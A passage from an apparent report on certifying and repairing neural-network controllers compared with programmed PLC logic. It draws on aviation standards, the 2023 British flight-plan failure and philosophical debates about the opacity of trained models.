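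Another approach is to approximate the network with something easier to read. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) describes two ways to do this. One converts a trained network into a "soft" decision tree, but each branch weighs all the inputs together, so the result is not a list of simple if-then rules. The other uses the network to guide a search for a short program that people can read directly. Either copy may behave differently from the original, as the decision trees for ACAS Xu did. If the network still controls the plant, those differences make the copy an unreliable explanation. If engineers install the readable program instead, they no longer need to explain the network, but they must check that the program controls the plant well enough.

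## Can a trained controller be approved and repaired as a programmed one can?

A controller that nobody can fully read may still be acceptable if engineers can show before deployment that it does its job, and can correct it when it doesn't. The main software safety standards were written for programs made of explicit instructions, and some of the evidence they require does not exist for a neural network.

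### What the standards ask of written code

The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which American and European regulators accept. Industry has a general standard, IEC 61508, and a version for process plants, IEC 61511. The two industrial standards cover safety functions, such as shutting down a reactor when its pressure gets too high, so they usually don't apply to the everyday control of a pump.

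All three standards ask developers to write down the requirements and trace each one to the design and the tests. DO-178C also asks for the reverse, so that each piece of code traces back to a requirement. For the tank program, the trace might look like this:

| Requirement | Code | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Run the pump while the tank is low | Rung 12 | Close the float switch and see the pump start |
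| Stop the pump after 10 seconds without flow | Rungs 12 and 340 | Run the pump with the flow switch off and see it stop |
| Let staff clear a trip | Rung 512 | Press the button and see DRY_TRIP turn off |

Comparing the requirements with the code shows which functions are missing and which rungs have no requirement, either because they are unnecessary or because they do something that nobody wrote down.

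Structural coverage checks whether the tests have exercised all the code. Counting executed rungs would prove little, because a PLC executes every rung in every scan. At its strictest level, DO-178C also requires tests to show that each condition can change the result by itself. Rung 12 needs three tests to show this. The pump should run when the tank is low and DRY_TRIP is off, and it should stop when either condition alone changes. If the tests based on the requirements don't show that a condition affects the result, the developer has to find out whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing or the condition is useless.

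### A network with three numbers

Now suppose the utility trains a very small network to set the pump's speed:

$$v = \max(0,\; 1.2\,d - 0.5\,p - 0.1)$$

Here $d$ is how empty the tank is (0 for full, 1 for empty), $p$ is the electricity price on a scale from 0 to 1, and $v$ is the speed as a share of the maximum, with any result above 1 meaning full speed. The network has to meet three requirements:

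| Situation | Required speed | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Tank empty, electricity expensive | 60% | 1.2 − 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.6 |
| Tank half full, electricity expensive | 0% | 0.6 − 0.5 − 0.1 = 0 |
| Tank half full, electricity cheap | 50% | 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 |

The controller meets all three requirements, but an engineer cannot assign the 1.2 to any one of them, because all three depend on it. The engineer can still work out every consequence by hand because the controller has only three numbers, whereas each of the collision-avoidance networks for drones has about 13,000.

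Measuring test coverage doesn't help either, because any input runs the whole formula. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can therefore give a network 100% coverage. Cofer had said in earlier slides (2023) that such coverage cannot reveal unintended behaviour or gaps in the training data. If the utility had left expensive electricity out of the data, no part of the formula would go unused in testing to reveal the omission.

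### What regulators propose instead

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) accepts that requirements may not fully describe the behaviour of a system that learns from data. It instead proposes learning assurance, a set of planned steps to show that developers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process, and that the trained model meets its requirements and works on new inputs.

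For the pump, a developer would define the range of levels, prices and flows that the controller must handle. They would show that the training data cover this range, including times when somebody has left the supply valve closed, and test the network on separate data. They would then freeze the network and show that the copy at the waterworks behaves the same way. An auditor could trace the requirements to the data and the training run without knowing what any weight is for.

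EASA also wants a numerical bound on how well a model will perform on inputs it has not seen. The simplest bound comes from counting. If a controller fails on a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs, its chance of passing $N$ independent tests is $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$N \approx \frac{3}{\varepsilon}$$

A developer needs about 3,000 tests without a failure to be 95% confident that a controller fails on fewer than one input in 1,000, and about three billion for a failure rate below one in a billion. The tests must also resemble real operation, which is hard to arrange for rare emergencies.

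This difficulty helps explain why regulators are starting with less critical uses. DO-178C grades software from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to E. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first reject applications with learned components at levels A or B. The FAA is proceeding one project at a time. It agreed with Collins Aerospace, an avionics maker, on how to certify a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins chose a level D function. DO-178C requires no structural coverage at that level, so the project did not have to work out how to show it for a network.

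These limits depend on somebody classifying the hazard correctly. Boeing rated a false activation of MCAS as "major", which normally corresponds to level C.

Aviation's rules for AI are unfinished. EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. Its latest draft guidance (EASA, 2026), which was open for comment until 12 August 2026, covers reinforcement learning for the first time. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency is moving towards separate requirements for each area of aviation. EASA and the FAA are also helping to write an international standard, ED-324. It was due in mid-2026, but EUROCAE, one of its two publishers, lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The first edition will cover only levels C and D.

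Even finished guidance may leave developers with a lot to work out. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that EASA sets objectives without prescribing methods for meeting them. They devised a way to specify the operating conditions for a neural collision-avoidance system, but caution that this meets only some of the objectives. The FAA worries instead that ED-324 focuses on how developers build a model and not enough on the finished model. This concern is sensible because a careful process can still produce a bad network.

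Industry is at an earlier stage. TR 5469 (ISO/IEC, 2024), a technical report on AI and functional safety, offers guidance but no mandatory requirements, according to the certification company Nemko. Its successor, TS 22440, will have separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. The comment period on a draft of the examples closed in April 2026. The 2025 guidance from CISA and its partner agencies sets no test comparable to tracing or coverage.

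In one arrangement in TR 5469, a conventional safety function protects equipment that an AI system controls. This largely avoids the problem, because engineers can approve the safety function by the usual methods. The distillation column at Yokkaichi uses this arrangement, and its old interlocks are still active around the learned controller. The arrangement protects only against the dangers that the safety function covers.

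### The flight plan that stopped two computers

Approval by the usual methods can also miss a serious fault. On 28 August 2023, a single flight plan shut down automatic flight-plan processing in Britain. The failure affected more than 700,000 passengers and others and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million, according to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024).

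NATS (En Route), or NERL, controls most of Britain's air traffic. Its flight-plan processor, FPRSA-R, works out which part of each route lies in British airspace and passes the details to controllers. Before a plan reaches FPRSA-R, the European agency Eurocontrol adds waypoints, the named positions that define a route. The plan that morning was for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris.

FPRSA-R correctly found where the plane would enter British airspace. It then searched the expanded route for an exit point and accepted a waypoint only if the airline's original plan also included it.

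| Possible exit | In the airline's plan? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SITET | No, Eurocontrol added it | Rejected |
| ETRAT | No, Eurocontrol added it | Rejected |
| DVL (Deauville, France) | The plan had a DVL, but it was Devil's Lake, North Dakota | Accepted |

The processor had now placed the plane's exit from British airspace in North Dakota, long before its entry. It detected the error and stopped, as its designers intended, to keep corrupt data from reaching controllers. The backup took over, ran the same software on the same plan and stopped too. All this took about 20 seconds. Staff could enter only about 60 plans an hour by hand, while the system typically handled 800 in a busy hour.

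| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:32 | Both processors stop |
| 08:59 | An engineer on site tries restarting the software |
| 10:12 | The on-call specialist, who has been working remotely, agrees to come in |
| 11:47 | The specialist arrives |
| 11:53 | NERL contacts a design expert |
| 12:39 | NERL and the design expert call the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft |
| 12:58 | The manufacturer tells them how to isolate the message |
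| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes |

The restarts failed because another system kept the plan until FPRSA-R had finished processing it. Each time the two systems reconnected, the plan arrived again and FPRSA-R stopped again. NERL's engineers knew each system well, but the manufacturer better understood how they worked together and found the solution within about half an hour of joining. Much of the four-and-a-half-hour delay came from travel and from NERL's procedure for calling in more expert staff, so its length is a poor measure of how hard the software was to understand.

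NERL soon installed a filter that kept the same combination of waypoints from reaching FPRSA-R. The underlying fault was a specific omission in the code. NERL's design document had required software that could handle duplicate waypoints, but Frequentis Comsoft missed the necessary logic during coding. Tracing each requirement to the code that implements it should catch this kind of omission.

Both companies argued that testing before the system entered service could not reasonably have found such an unusual case. The processor had handled over 15 million plans without encountering it. By the formula above, such a record would give 95% confidence that fewer than one plan in five million causes a failure. Even so low a rate matters when one failure stops the processing of every other plan. The panel concluded that the system should have been able to set a bad plan aside and continue.

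### How long did it take to find the cause?

The clocks in this table start at the visible failure, except in the Ohio case, where they start at the blackout.

| Case | What people had to find | Time to find or announce it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio alarms, 2003 | A timing error between two processes | About eight weeks | Corrected code |
| South Australia, 2016 | The turbines' limit on voltage dips | Five days or less | A higher limit |
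| MCAS, 2018 | Repeated trimming after a false sensor reading | Eight days | Redesigned software, back in service after two years |
| British flight plans, 2023 | The plan that stopped both processors | About four and a half hours | A filter, then the missing logic |

The times are not directly comparable, because GE's engineers had to reproduce an error that depended on milliseconds, while Boeing already knew its own rule and only had to connect it with the crash. These cases are also famous and were investigated unusually thoroughly. They show that specialists with access can find a specific fault in written rules, sometimes very quickly, though the longest search took weeks.

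Diagnosing a learned controller need not be slower at every step. The urgent task in Britain was to identify the input that caused the failure, and engineers could do the same for a neural network by replaying its logged inputs. Explaining why that input caused the failure would be harder, because a neural network that mishandled the flight plan might have no gap comparable to the missing logic in FPRSA-R.

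### Repair by patch and by retraining

An engineer can patch a programmed controller by adding a rule that applies only in one situation, such as running the pump faster when the tank is empty and electricity is expensive. Retraining a trained controller to do the same changes numbers that it also uses in other situations.

Suppose the utility wants 80% speed in that situation instead of 60%. If the training algorithm corrects only this case, with the smallest possible change to the three numbers, it moves each of them by about 0.067. If it trains on all three requirements together, it can arrive at

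$$v = \max(0,\; 1.6\,d - 0.5\,p - 0.3)$$

| Situation | Before | Correcting one case | Training on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank empty, electricity expensive | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| Tank half full, electricity expensive | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| Tank half full, electricity cheap | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| Tank 80% full, electricity cheap | 14% | 22% | 2% |

Correcting one case makes the pump run on expensive electricity when the tank is half full, which breaks a requirement. Training on all three cases avoids this but nearly stops the pump in the last situation, which nobody had included. A larger network can more easily change one response without changing the others, but the side effects of correcting it are harder to foresee.

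The first collision-avoidance network for drones, built for a real control problem, was trained to reproduce a table of advice, but its advice still differed from the table's in about 2% of situations. Training is therefore an imprecise way to set individual answers. This figure does not cover retraining a controller already in service, and the companies that run the learned controllers at Yokkaichi, Kawasaki and Fadhili have not published such a measurement.

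Engineers can often avoid retraining by putting a filter in front of a network, as NERL did with its processor, or a written limit behind it. Werner and colleagues describe a hybrid called Safety Net, which compresses the collision-avoidance data with networks but keeps the result correct. Such a hybrid can store the situations that the network gets wrong in a separate table and check that table first. This makes each correction as specific as a patch. But somebody must know the right answer for every exception, and a plant with many exceptions would gradually acquire a second set of rules to maintain.

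If engineers retrain a controller, they need to repeat much of the approval. They can rerun the tests and, for small networks, any proofs. The FAA's first approvals will cover only networks that stay fixed in service, which would exclude BCOOLER, the cooling controller that retrained every day.

### Much old code never had this approval

Defenders of learned controllers can reply that most legacy automation never met these standards, and they are largely right. Fischer's manufacturers often copied and edited old programs, and the industrial standards do not cover most ordinary pump control. A utility that demands a full trace from a learned controller but has none for its PLC programs is applying a double standard.

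Official oversight has gaps as well. The Civil Aviation Authority audited 38 of the 101 changes that NERL notified it of in 2023, and had audited none of the upgrades to FPRSA-R. It chose which changes to audit by their risk to safety. That was defensible, since the failure caused no reported safety incidents, but it left the risk of disruption unexamined. NERL had found it "effectively impossible" to keep an up-to-date map of how all its systems fit together.

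Patches to old code can also break things, as happened with the same processor. In June 2024, ten months after the failure, NERL discovered that the original 2018 version of FPRSA-R would not have failed on the flight plan. That version had the same gap in its logic, but a separate check would have caught the nonsensical result and sent the plan to staff. NERL had not known about this check, and Frequentis Comsoft left it out when it rewrote much of the software in 2021 to support a change in Scottish airspace.

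Retraining is more like that rewrite than a change to one rung, because it can alter behaviour far from the intended correction. After either, engineers can run the old and new versions side by side and examine every difference. Replaying past flight plans would not have exposed the missing check, since no past plan had needed it, so engineers would have had to invent unlikely ones. A computer can compare two versions of the three-number pump network at every combination of 101 tank levels and 101 prices, 10,201 in all, almost instantly. BCOOLER had 50 inputs, and even ten values for each would give $10^{50}$ combinations. Engineers can use the changed lines in a small code patch to choose which combinations to try, but two versions of a network differ only in a long list of weights.

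## Does training create a kind of opacity that written rules never had?

After retraining a controller, engineers can list every weight that changed and still not know what the network has learned. An engineer who compares two versions of a badly organised PLC program may understand the change no better. Philosophers disagree about whether these are the same problem. If they are, the usual remedies for large programs, such as documentation and testing, should also work for trained controllers. If training creates a new kind of opacity, engineers will need other remedies as well.

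### What did the network find in the data?

Boge, in *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge*, grants that a complex computer simulation can be as hard to follow as a neural network. With either, people may not know how it works in detail or what happened in a particular run. With a network, they may also not know what information it has extracted from its data, a gap Boge considers unique to AI systems.

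The main example comes from particle physics, and Boge and Grünke (2019), in *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, give the details. The physicists Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek trained a network to separate simulated collisions that produced a hypothetical new particle from ordinary ones. Both kinds of collision ended with an electron and a positron, and the network received the energy $E$ and momentum $\mathbf{p}$ of each. It did not receive the mass of whatever had produced the pair, which physicists calculate (in suitable units) from

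$$m^2 = (E_1+E_2)^2 - |\mathbf{p}_1+\mathbf{p}_2|^2$$

To test whether the network was using the mass anyway, the physicists removed it from the data by a method they called planing. They weighted the collisions so that every mass was equally common, then measured how well the network could still tell the two kinds apart. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, the score fell to about 0.5 for one version of the particle. For another version it stayed above 0.6, and reached 0.5 only when they also removed a quantity describing the directions of the electron and positron. The network had evidently learned both quantities on its own.

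Engineers could use the same method on a controller. Suppose the water utility trains a network on old records to predict when an experienced operator would run the pump, and an engineer suspects that the network relies on the time of day.

| Records | Number | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump running, night | 80 | 1/80 | 1 |
| Pump running, day | 20 | 1/20 | 1 |
| Pump idle, night | 20 | 1/20 | 1 |
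| Pump idle, day | 80 | 1/80 | 1 |

With these weights, night makes up half of both groups, so knowing whether it is night no longer helps tell them apart. If a network trained on the weighted records does no better than chance, the original network was probably relying on the time of day, or on something that varies with it, such as the electricity price.

Planing can test only the explanations that somebody has already thought of. The physicists had simulated the new particle themselves and knew that its mass would matter. Boge and Grünke add that the method narrows down the possible explanations but does not produce one. An engineer who never suspected a faulty sensor would not test for it, even if the controller had learned to correct for it, as BCOOLER did.

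But this gap is older than neural networks. In the factory with seven flow meters, somebody had adjusted the numbers in a PLC program until the calculated volume was close to the real one. Those numbers might have made up for missed pulses, a worn meter or a wrong pipe diameter, and the person could have tuned them without knowing which. Some parts of the particle-physics simulations that Boge and Grünke describe have the same problem, because they are just functions that physicists fitted to measurements. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) also describes a modeller's uncertainty about why a simulation works, and that uncertainty need not come from the number of steps in the simulation.

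Boge is right that fitting numbers to data raises a separate question about what the fit reflects. But engineers were fitting numbers to data long before neural networks. The question arises for a few numbers in the flow program and for nearly all of them in a trained controller.

### Size and the order of the data

Anders Søgaard argues that the opacity of deep networks is not unique to them. A model is inference-opaque if experts cannot tell by inspecting it why it generally gives a certain output for a certain input. It is training-opaque if they cannot say how its parameters came from its training data. To find what causes opacity, Søgaard adds one property of deep networks to a model that people consider readable, such as a small decision tree, and asks whether the model becomes opaque.

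The verdicts below are Søgaard's, and the examples apply them to control systems.

| Property | Example in a control system | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Thousands of connected rungs | Yes | No |
| Continuous values | A PID loop's output | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | A pump that starts below a certain level | No | No |
| Internal values with no assigned meaning | An unnamed mixture of several readings | No | No |
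| Training in small steps | A setting that somebody adjusts after each incident | No | Yes, if the order affects the result |

Søgaard has no proof that size is the only cause of inference-opacity, but knows of no small model that has it. Boge disagrees, writing that even in rather small networks it is not initially clear what the individual units do.

A very small network can test this. Suppose the tank has two float switches, A and B, with the value 1 when closed and 0 when open, and a warning light should come on when they disagree. In ladder logic, the rule is "A closed and B open, or B closed and A open". A network with two internal units can do the same job:

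$$y = \max(0,\;A+B) - 2\max(0,\;A+B-1)$$

| Switches | First unit | Second unit | Light ($y$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both open | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One closed | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both closed | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The formula is puzzling at first, but the table shows that the first unit counts the closed switches and the second detects when both are closed. So Boge is right about first impressions, and Søgaard is right that a small network becomes clear after a little work.

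A PLC program with thousands of rungs is harder to classify. A decision tree with thousands of nested conditions would be inference-opaque by Søgaard's test, and the conveyor software that Fischer studied, with its tangle of flag variables, probably would be too. But the total number of rungs overstates how hard a tidy program is to understand. If only 12 of its 5,000 rungs can affect a certain pump, an engineer needs to read only those 12 to understand how the program controls it. By contrast, nearly all of the roughly 13,000 numbers in each drone collision-avoidance network can affect every score.

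Søgaard anticipates this reply, arguing that people can check a model's parts one by one when only a few determine the answer, but lose track when many do. An output often depends on only a few parts in a ladder program, but rarely does in a densely connected network. The relevant measure of size is therefore the number of parts behind one output. Even that number can mislead, because each latch like DRY_TRIP can double the number of states a program may be in. If a pump depends on 20 latches, the same sensor readings could occur in up to 1,048,576 different internal states.

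Training-opacity has little to do with size. According to Søgaard, even a network with two weights would have it, because training may have adjusted each weight in response to thousands of examples, and developers often keep no record of their order. Some methods of growing decision trees have the same problem, so it is not unique to neural networks. But those trees are also trained models, so Søgaard's argument leaves open whether written rules can be training-opaque.

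A written rule can be opaque too if people tune it by hand. For example, a technician might change the delay before a tank's pump starts after every complaint, adding 5 seconds when waves start the pump needlessly and halving the delay when the tank runs too low.

| Order of complaints | Original delay | After the first | After the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waves, then low tank | 20 s | 25 s | 12.5 s |
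| Low tank, then waves | 20 s | 10 s | 15 s |

The same two complaints produce different delays, and an engineer who inherits a delay of 12.5 seconds without a log cannot say how it was reached. The owner of a learned controller may be better off, because developers can save the training data, their order and the starting weights, then run the training again, while nobody can repeat the twenty years of night call-outs behind a set of written rules.

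But rerunning the training would not explain it. Boge and Grünke mention a network with five internal layers of 300 units each. A signal can take any of about 2.4 trillion ($300^5$) routes through them, and training can involve tens of thousands of passes through the data. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) points out that even designers with full access to this process may not understand how the network learns.

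Operators might not need that history. Søgaard observes that random starting weights could, by extraordinary luck, be identical to the weights of a trained network. The two networks would be equally hard to read, although one had not been trained on any data. The history is still useful evidence about where a controller may fail. An engineer who knows that the supply valve was never closed in the training data has good reason to test the controller with the valve closed.

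### A new dimension but no new depth

Boge and Grünke ask a different question about opacity, namely who could overcome it. They take two levels from Humphreys and add a third.

| Level | Definition | Example without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque | A person does not know everything relevant at a given time | An operator has never heard of the pump's delay |
| Essentially opaque | That person can never know it all, given their nature | Perhaps 100 million lines of compiled simulation code at CERN |
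| Fundamentally opaque | Nobody, whatever their nature, can ever know it all | Possibly the exact velocity of a particle in one version of quantum theory |

They imagine Laplace's demon, a being with unlimited powers of calculation, to separate the second level from the third. The demon could follow every line of the simulation code. It could also follow every step of a training run if it knew the data and the starting weights, so neither the code nor the training run is fundamentally opaque.

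People can partly understand a large program by dividing up the work. ATLAS, one of CERN's experiments, has about 250,000 lines of code specific to its simulations, with about 70,000 lines of comments, and runs one set of automatic tests daily. The engineers who inherited uncommented PLC programs had no such help, although their programs were far smaller.

Boge and Grünke trace the opacity of simulations and trained networks to different sources. A simulation is opaque mainly because it is complex, and scientists repeatedly step in to tune it. A training algorithm adjusts the network by itself, and the finished weights do not show the steps it took. Even so, they regard this as a continuation of older technology, because researchers have always used instruments they only partly understood. Boge explains that even manufacturers know their instruments partly through rules of thumb, measurement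 and experience.

One kind of ignorance might defeat even the demon. A network may find a real pattern in data without giving anyone a theory of what produces the pattern, and there may be no systematic procedure for finding one. This happened without computers too. In 1885 Johann Balmer found a formula for the wavelengths of visible light that hydrogen emits:

$$\lambda = 364.5\ \text{nm} \times \frac{n^2}{n^2-4}$$

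Setting $n$ to 3 in Balmer's formula gives 656 nanometres, the red line in hydrogen's spectrum. Balmer could not say why the formula worked, and physicists could not explain it until early quantum theory, decades later. Boge and Grünke conclude that none of the kinds of opacity they identify is unique to machine learning.

This seems to contradict Boge's claim that AI brings something new. Boge answers that AI adds a new dimension of opacity without making it deeper, where "dimension" means what people do not know and "depth" means who could find it out. One engineer may not know which rung is holding a pump off, and another may not know that a network relies on the time of day. They lack different kinds of knowledge, but both could get it.

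That makes the two claims consistent. The Balmer example does not perfectly match a trained controller, though, because Balmer could write down the pattern, while the owner of a network may have accurate predictions without being able to state the pattern behind them.

### Is inscrutability a choice?

Kroll (2018) argues in *The fallacy of inscrutability* that no software is wholly inscrutable. People build a system for a purpose and decide that it is fit for that purpose, so they must have reasons that others can examine. Outsiders can also study its inputs, outputs and effects. Kroll calls it malpractice for a company to deploy a system without adequate grounds for trusting it. In this view, opacity mostly reflects the power that those who control a system have over the people it affects.

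This describes MCAS well, since Boeing knew the rule and chose to leave it out of the manuals. It fits the frozen alarms in Ohio less well, because nobody chose the timing error, and even GE's engineers took weeks to find it. Somebody did choose to run the alarms without a watchdog, as Kroll could point out, but a watchdog would have revealed only that the alarms had stopped.

Kroll also asks designers to record which alternatives they considered and why they rejected them. A note reading "20 seconds, to stagger the pumps after a power cut" would have spared the tank's next engineer a lot of trouble. But Kroll is too optimistic in saying that information about design decisions is always available, as the nuclear plants that lost part of their design basis show. Calling such losses malpractice may be fair, but it does not recover the information for the people who later run the plant.

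Kroll concedes that the mechanism of a learned controller is generally difficult to understand, but thinks people often do not need to understand it. BCOOLER's trials, for example, gave its developers good evidence that it saved energy, which is a reason to install it. But an operator diagnosing a fault needs to know why the controller chose a particular setting, and that evidence does not explain it.

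Arguably, ordinary software creates a bigger gap in knowledge between developers and outsiders than machine learning does. Its programmers can read the code, while most outsiders cannot. The weights of a large network are obscure even to its developers, so an outside auditor with the same access would start at less of a disadvantage. The training code is often short and standard, so the auditor could concentrate on the data and the model's design.

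A smaller gap in knowledge would have been welcome in South Australia, where the turbine makers knew about the limit on voltage dips and the grid operator did not. But a vendor could keep its training data and test results secret just as easily as a setting. Equal ignorance is also a problem, because if nobody understands a controller better than its owner does, the owner has nobody to ask for help. During Britain's flight-plan failure, the engineers could turn to a manufacturer that understood the software better than they did.

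### A lost reason and a reason that never existed

The reason for a 20-second delay in a written rule may be lost, but a design record can preserve it. A single weight in a trained neural network has no such reason to preserve, because nobody chose its value. This looks like a real difference between the two technologies.

For many weights, the question does not even make sense. Take one of the $\max(0, x)$ units in a collision-avoidance network. Since

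$$\max(0,\;x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\max(0,\;2x)$$

an engineer can double the unit's constant and every weight going into it, halve the weights coming out, and leave the network's behaviour exactly as it was. The units in a layer can also swap places, along with their connections. Ten units have 3,628,800 possible orders, all giving the same outputs. Asking why a weight is 1.2 and not 2.4 may therefore be like asking why a programmer used memory location M14.2 and not M14.3. It is more useful to ask why the controller starts the pump at a certain level.

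Written rules can also lack reasons when their thresholds are tuned by trial and error. If an engineer lengthened the tank's delay until the needless starts ended, the only reason for 20 seconds rather than 19 or 21 is that the engineer stopped there. But the engineer did know why the tank needed a delay and what problem the tuning was meant to solve, and the number serves only that purpose.

A computed table is closer to a neural network than written rules are, but an engineer can still state what each entry in the ACAS X collision-avoidance table means. It is the expected penalty for giving a particular advisory in a particular situation. Anyone who repeats the calculation with the same model and penalties will get the same table, apart from rounding. A weight in a network trained to imitate the table has no such meaning by itself, and another training run could produce quite different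 weights.

| Number | How it got its value | Reason for that value | What an engineer can do if records are missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed limit for a reactor | A designer calculated it | A specific danger | Search for the old reason or calculate a new limit |
| Hand-tuned pump delay | A technician tried several values | It worked well enough | Repeat the tuning |
| Entry in a collision-avoidance table | A computer calculated the expected cost | It follows from the model and the costs | Work out a new model and costs |
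| Weight in a network | An algorithm adjusted it with all the others | None of its own | Test the whole network or train a new one |

The reasons in this table therefore become less specific from top to bottom, a trend that began before engineers used neural networks. A network's weights are still an extreme case. Somebody chose the network's data, its design and what counted as success, and could have recorded reasons for each. But the controller's behaviour also depends on the weights themselves, which may be thousands of numbers that nobody chose individually.

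Developers can choose how much of a trained controller has reasons behind it. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, compares two ways of getting features from brain scans for a neural network. A psychiatrist can choose measurements that matter in psychiatry, such as cortical thickness, or the network can construct its own features from the images. The network's features are harder to check against what psychiatrists know. For the tank, engineers could supply "minutes since the pump last stopped" as an input because frequent starts wear out the motor. They would then have a reason for using that input, but not for the weights attached to it.

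The distinction matters most when somebody wants to change the controller. The tank's delay may have a purpose that nobody remembers, such as staggering the district's pumps. A trained controller may instead have acquired a useful behavior that nobody intended. For example, if its simulator included power cuts, it might have learned to start the pumps at different times. Changing it without testing for this would be as risky as changing the delay without knowing its purpose. An engineer might learn that purpose from an old drawing or a retired colleague, but for the trained controller there are only training records and tests to consult.

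Written rules can also contain knowledge that no log contains. An engineer can add DRY_TRIP before any pump has ever run dry, because they know what a closed valve would do. A network trained only on the plant's records would have no example of a pump running dry. Its developers would have to account for the danger themselves, through a simulation, a penalty or a written limit. If a utility forgets why it has DRY_TRIP and removes it, training a new controller on years of uneventful operation will not bring the protection back.
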